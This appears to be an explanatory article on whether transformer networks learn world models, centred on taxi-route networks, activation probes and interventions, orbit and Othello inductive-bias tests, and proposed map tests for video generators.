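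To draw the map implied by the random-walk network, Vafa and colleagues collected its routes between 6,400 pairs of places. Their program kept all the intersections in their true positions and added a false street only when a generated route left no alternative. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the network's own errors. This produced a map much closer to the real one, so random errors could not explain the map's flaws. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

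### The map inside the taxi model

Two years later, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) reached a different conclusion about the same random-walk network by studying its activations. Averaging the activations for each intersection gave a direction that represents it. These directions identified the current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Probes also predicted which intersection a given turn leads to, with 89% accuracy at intersections left out of the probes' training.

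They tested whether the network uses this information by "teleporting" the taxi. They subtracted the direction for the current intersection, added the direction for another one next to the destination, and checked whether the network then chose the turn that leads from the new position to the destination. It did so in 93% of 200 trials, compared with none without the edit and 8% when they inserted random intersections.

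The network made the illegal turns because it lost track of the taxi's position. It represents thousands of intersections as directions in a space of a few hundred dimensions, so the directions overlap. Late in a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens and noise grows, and the direction for another intersection can become the strongest. The network then picks a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not where the taxi is. Positions this late in a ride and this far from the destination made up 0.1% of the positions in training but 5.4% in the map test, where 8.5% of rides included an illegal turn. At that rate, about 540 of 6,400 routes would add false streets to the reconstructed map.

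The compression score measured something different from what Vafa and colleagues intended. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that end at the same intersection. They could identify the correct intersection from the activations after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The errors arose later, during the long continuations. When they reinforced the signal for the correct position after every turn, the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

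The lost-map explanation is right for the random-walk network, and the original conclusion about that network was wrong, but the conclusion holds up much better for the shortest-path networks. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position for only 13% of intersections in the plain version and 17% in the traffic version, and teleporting seldom worked. These networks did encode the rough direction of the destination. All the networks had scored nearly 100% on legal turns, although only one held a good map.

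Networks with about equally good maps can differ in how well they navigate. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used a network with 88 million parameters in 48 narrow layers and tested it on routes that required planning no further ahead than its training had. Beckmann and colleagues found that a network of this shape, trained on random walks, stayed on real streets in 96.7% of rides. This was more than the original 1.5-billion-parameter network, which had an about equally good map but lost its position more often.

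### Extending what a model has learned

In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a trained network uses the right structure when it learns something new. They trained it further on small datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the world, then examined its answers on new cases. A network that uses the right structure should give the same answer for two inputs that lead to the same state, and usually different answers for inputs that lead to different states. They call this test an inductive bias probe because it measures which patterns a network tends to assume when it has little data.

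Researchers trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted them with an R² above 0.9999. After extra training on the forces that act on the planets, it should have been able to apply Newton's law, in which force depends on both masses and falls with the square of the distance. But its predictions implied a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and in one case the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of one mass. A comparison method with access to the true masses, positions and speeds recovered Newton's law every time.

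Vafa and colleagues took a network trained on Othello moves and trained it further to output the board. The board was often wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board matched those on the true one. The network seemed to have learned enough about the board to determine the legal next moves. On new tasks, networks also treated different boards with the same legal moves as similar.

The taxi network groups its intersections in the same way, with similar directions for those that allow the same turns. But it also had a faithful map, so this kind of grouping does not show that a map is missing. Poor results on a new task are also ambiguous, because a short round of extra training may fail to use information the network holds. The orbit result is still a strong warning, because the network predicted the planets' motion almost perfectly and the rule it needed fits on one line.

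### From taxi routes to pictures

All of these networks are sequence models that output moves, compass directions or coordinates rather than images, so the taxi results don't measure image or video generators. Vafa and colleagues also restricted their method to worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules, while a city seen through a camera has endlessly many views.

Every route in the taxi network's training data had exact labels for its start and destination, and the random-walk data included 91 million trips through one city. A generator trains on photographs from all over the world, which seldom come with precise locations. But a photograph contains depth cues and shows several buildings at once, while the directions in the taxi data, such as "N" and "NE", contain no distances. Generators should therefore learn geometry more easily than the taxi network, but may be worse at learning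 the map of a particular city.

The choice of training data probably matters for image and video generators too. Tourist photographs resemble the shortest-path data because they cover a few popular spots and views. Footage from survey cars that drive every street is closer to the random walks. If the analogy holds, a generator trained mostly on tourist photographs could draw each landmark convincingly and still get the layout wrong as soon as the camera leaves the usual route.

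The compression test would also work with pictures. A generator could make two separate clips of walks to the same real corner, one from the north and one from the east, both ending with the camera in the same pose. In a return test, the generator can copy its own earlier frames, but these two clips share no memory. If neither the prompts nor the starting images show the corner, the last frames can agree on its buildings only through information stored in the network. Under the geometry-only hypothesis, the two corners should both look plausible but have different buildings. Under the lost-map hypothesis, they should resemble each other more than two clips of different corners in the same city do. A patchwork generator should produce matching corners only where the training data contains photographs close to the final view.

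### From a wrong picture to a missing map

The taxi network shows that wrong output alone does not prove that a world model is missing. With video generators, an apparent error may also arise because the camera stopped short of the requested position, as with HY-WorldPlay's ruins, because the generator misread the prompt, or because the scoring software failed on an unusual clip.

A wrong layout is stronger evidence that a generator lacks a detailed map when researchers can rule out other causes and the error persists over many attempts. A generator that has a map but fails at random to use it should still draw the real street more often than other streets, and an average over many pictures should reveal this. Tan's test of street blocks took such an average, and the right names helped only slightly more than wrong ones. If the generators had a detailed map and only occasionally failed to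 use it, the effect would have been larger.

An average cannot rule out a map that never affects the generator's output. The taxi network's map did affect its output, since the network usually reached its destination. If a network stored the true layout of a street but that layout never influenced a picture, researchers could detect it only by studying the activations or training the network further. Such a map would not help anyone who needs a correct view of the street.

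### From a readable map to a map in use

A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the model the probe finds, and the shortest-path taxi networks are the clearest example. Vafa and colleagues' probe identified the intersection in 91% of cases, but a few detours made the routes invalid. The 2025 study points out that several descriptions of a situation may be readable from the same activations, and that a probe cannot determine which one the network relies on.

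Probes on filmed clips test only how well a video generator perceives a supplied scene. Their results support the geometry-only hypothesis but cannot distinguish it from the lost-map hypothesis.

Interventions are better evidence that a model uses information, but they need controls. Esmati and colleagues added noise to each of Wan's 30 blocks in turn while it generated clips, then used their probes to measure how much less plausible the results were. Plausibility fell most when the noise was in the early blocks, especially blocks 3 to 5, although it was easiest to read around block 22. The information may form early and become readable later. But noise in an early block also disturbs everything the later blocks compute, so the experiment does not show that the early blocks specialise in physics. The teleporting test is more convincing because the change is specific, the predicted result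 is one particular turn, and the control is an equally large edit using random intersections.

A comparable test of the lost-map hypothesis needs a probe that reads true map positions from a generator given only a place name. The probe must do this better than an equally flexible readout of the generator's own unfinished picture, as in Ghorbani's study. Researchers would then strengthen the signal for the true position, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi, and check whether tower B moves to pixel 333. If the tower moved there much more often than after a random edit of the same size, the generator would have both a map of the place and a way to use it.
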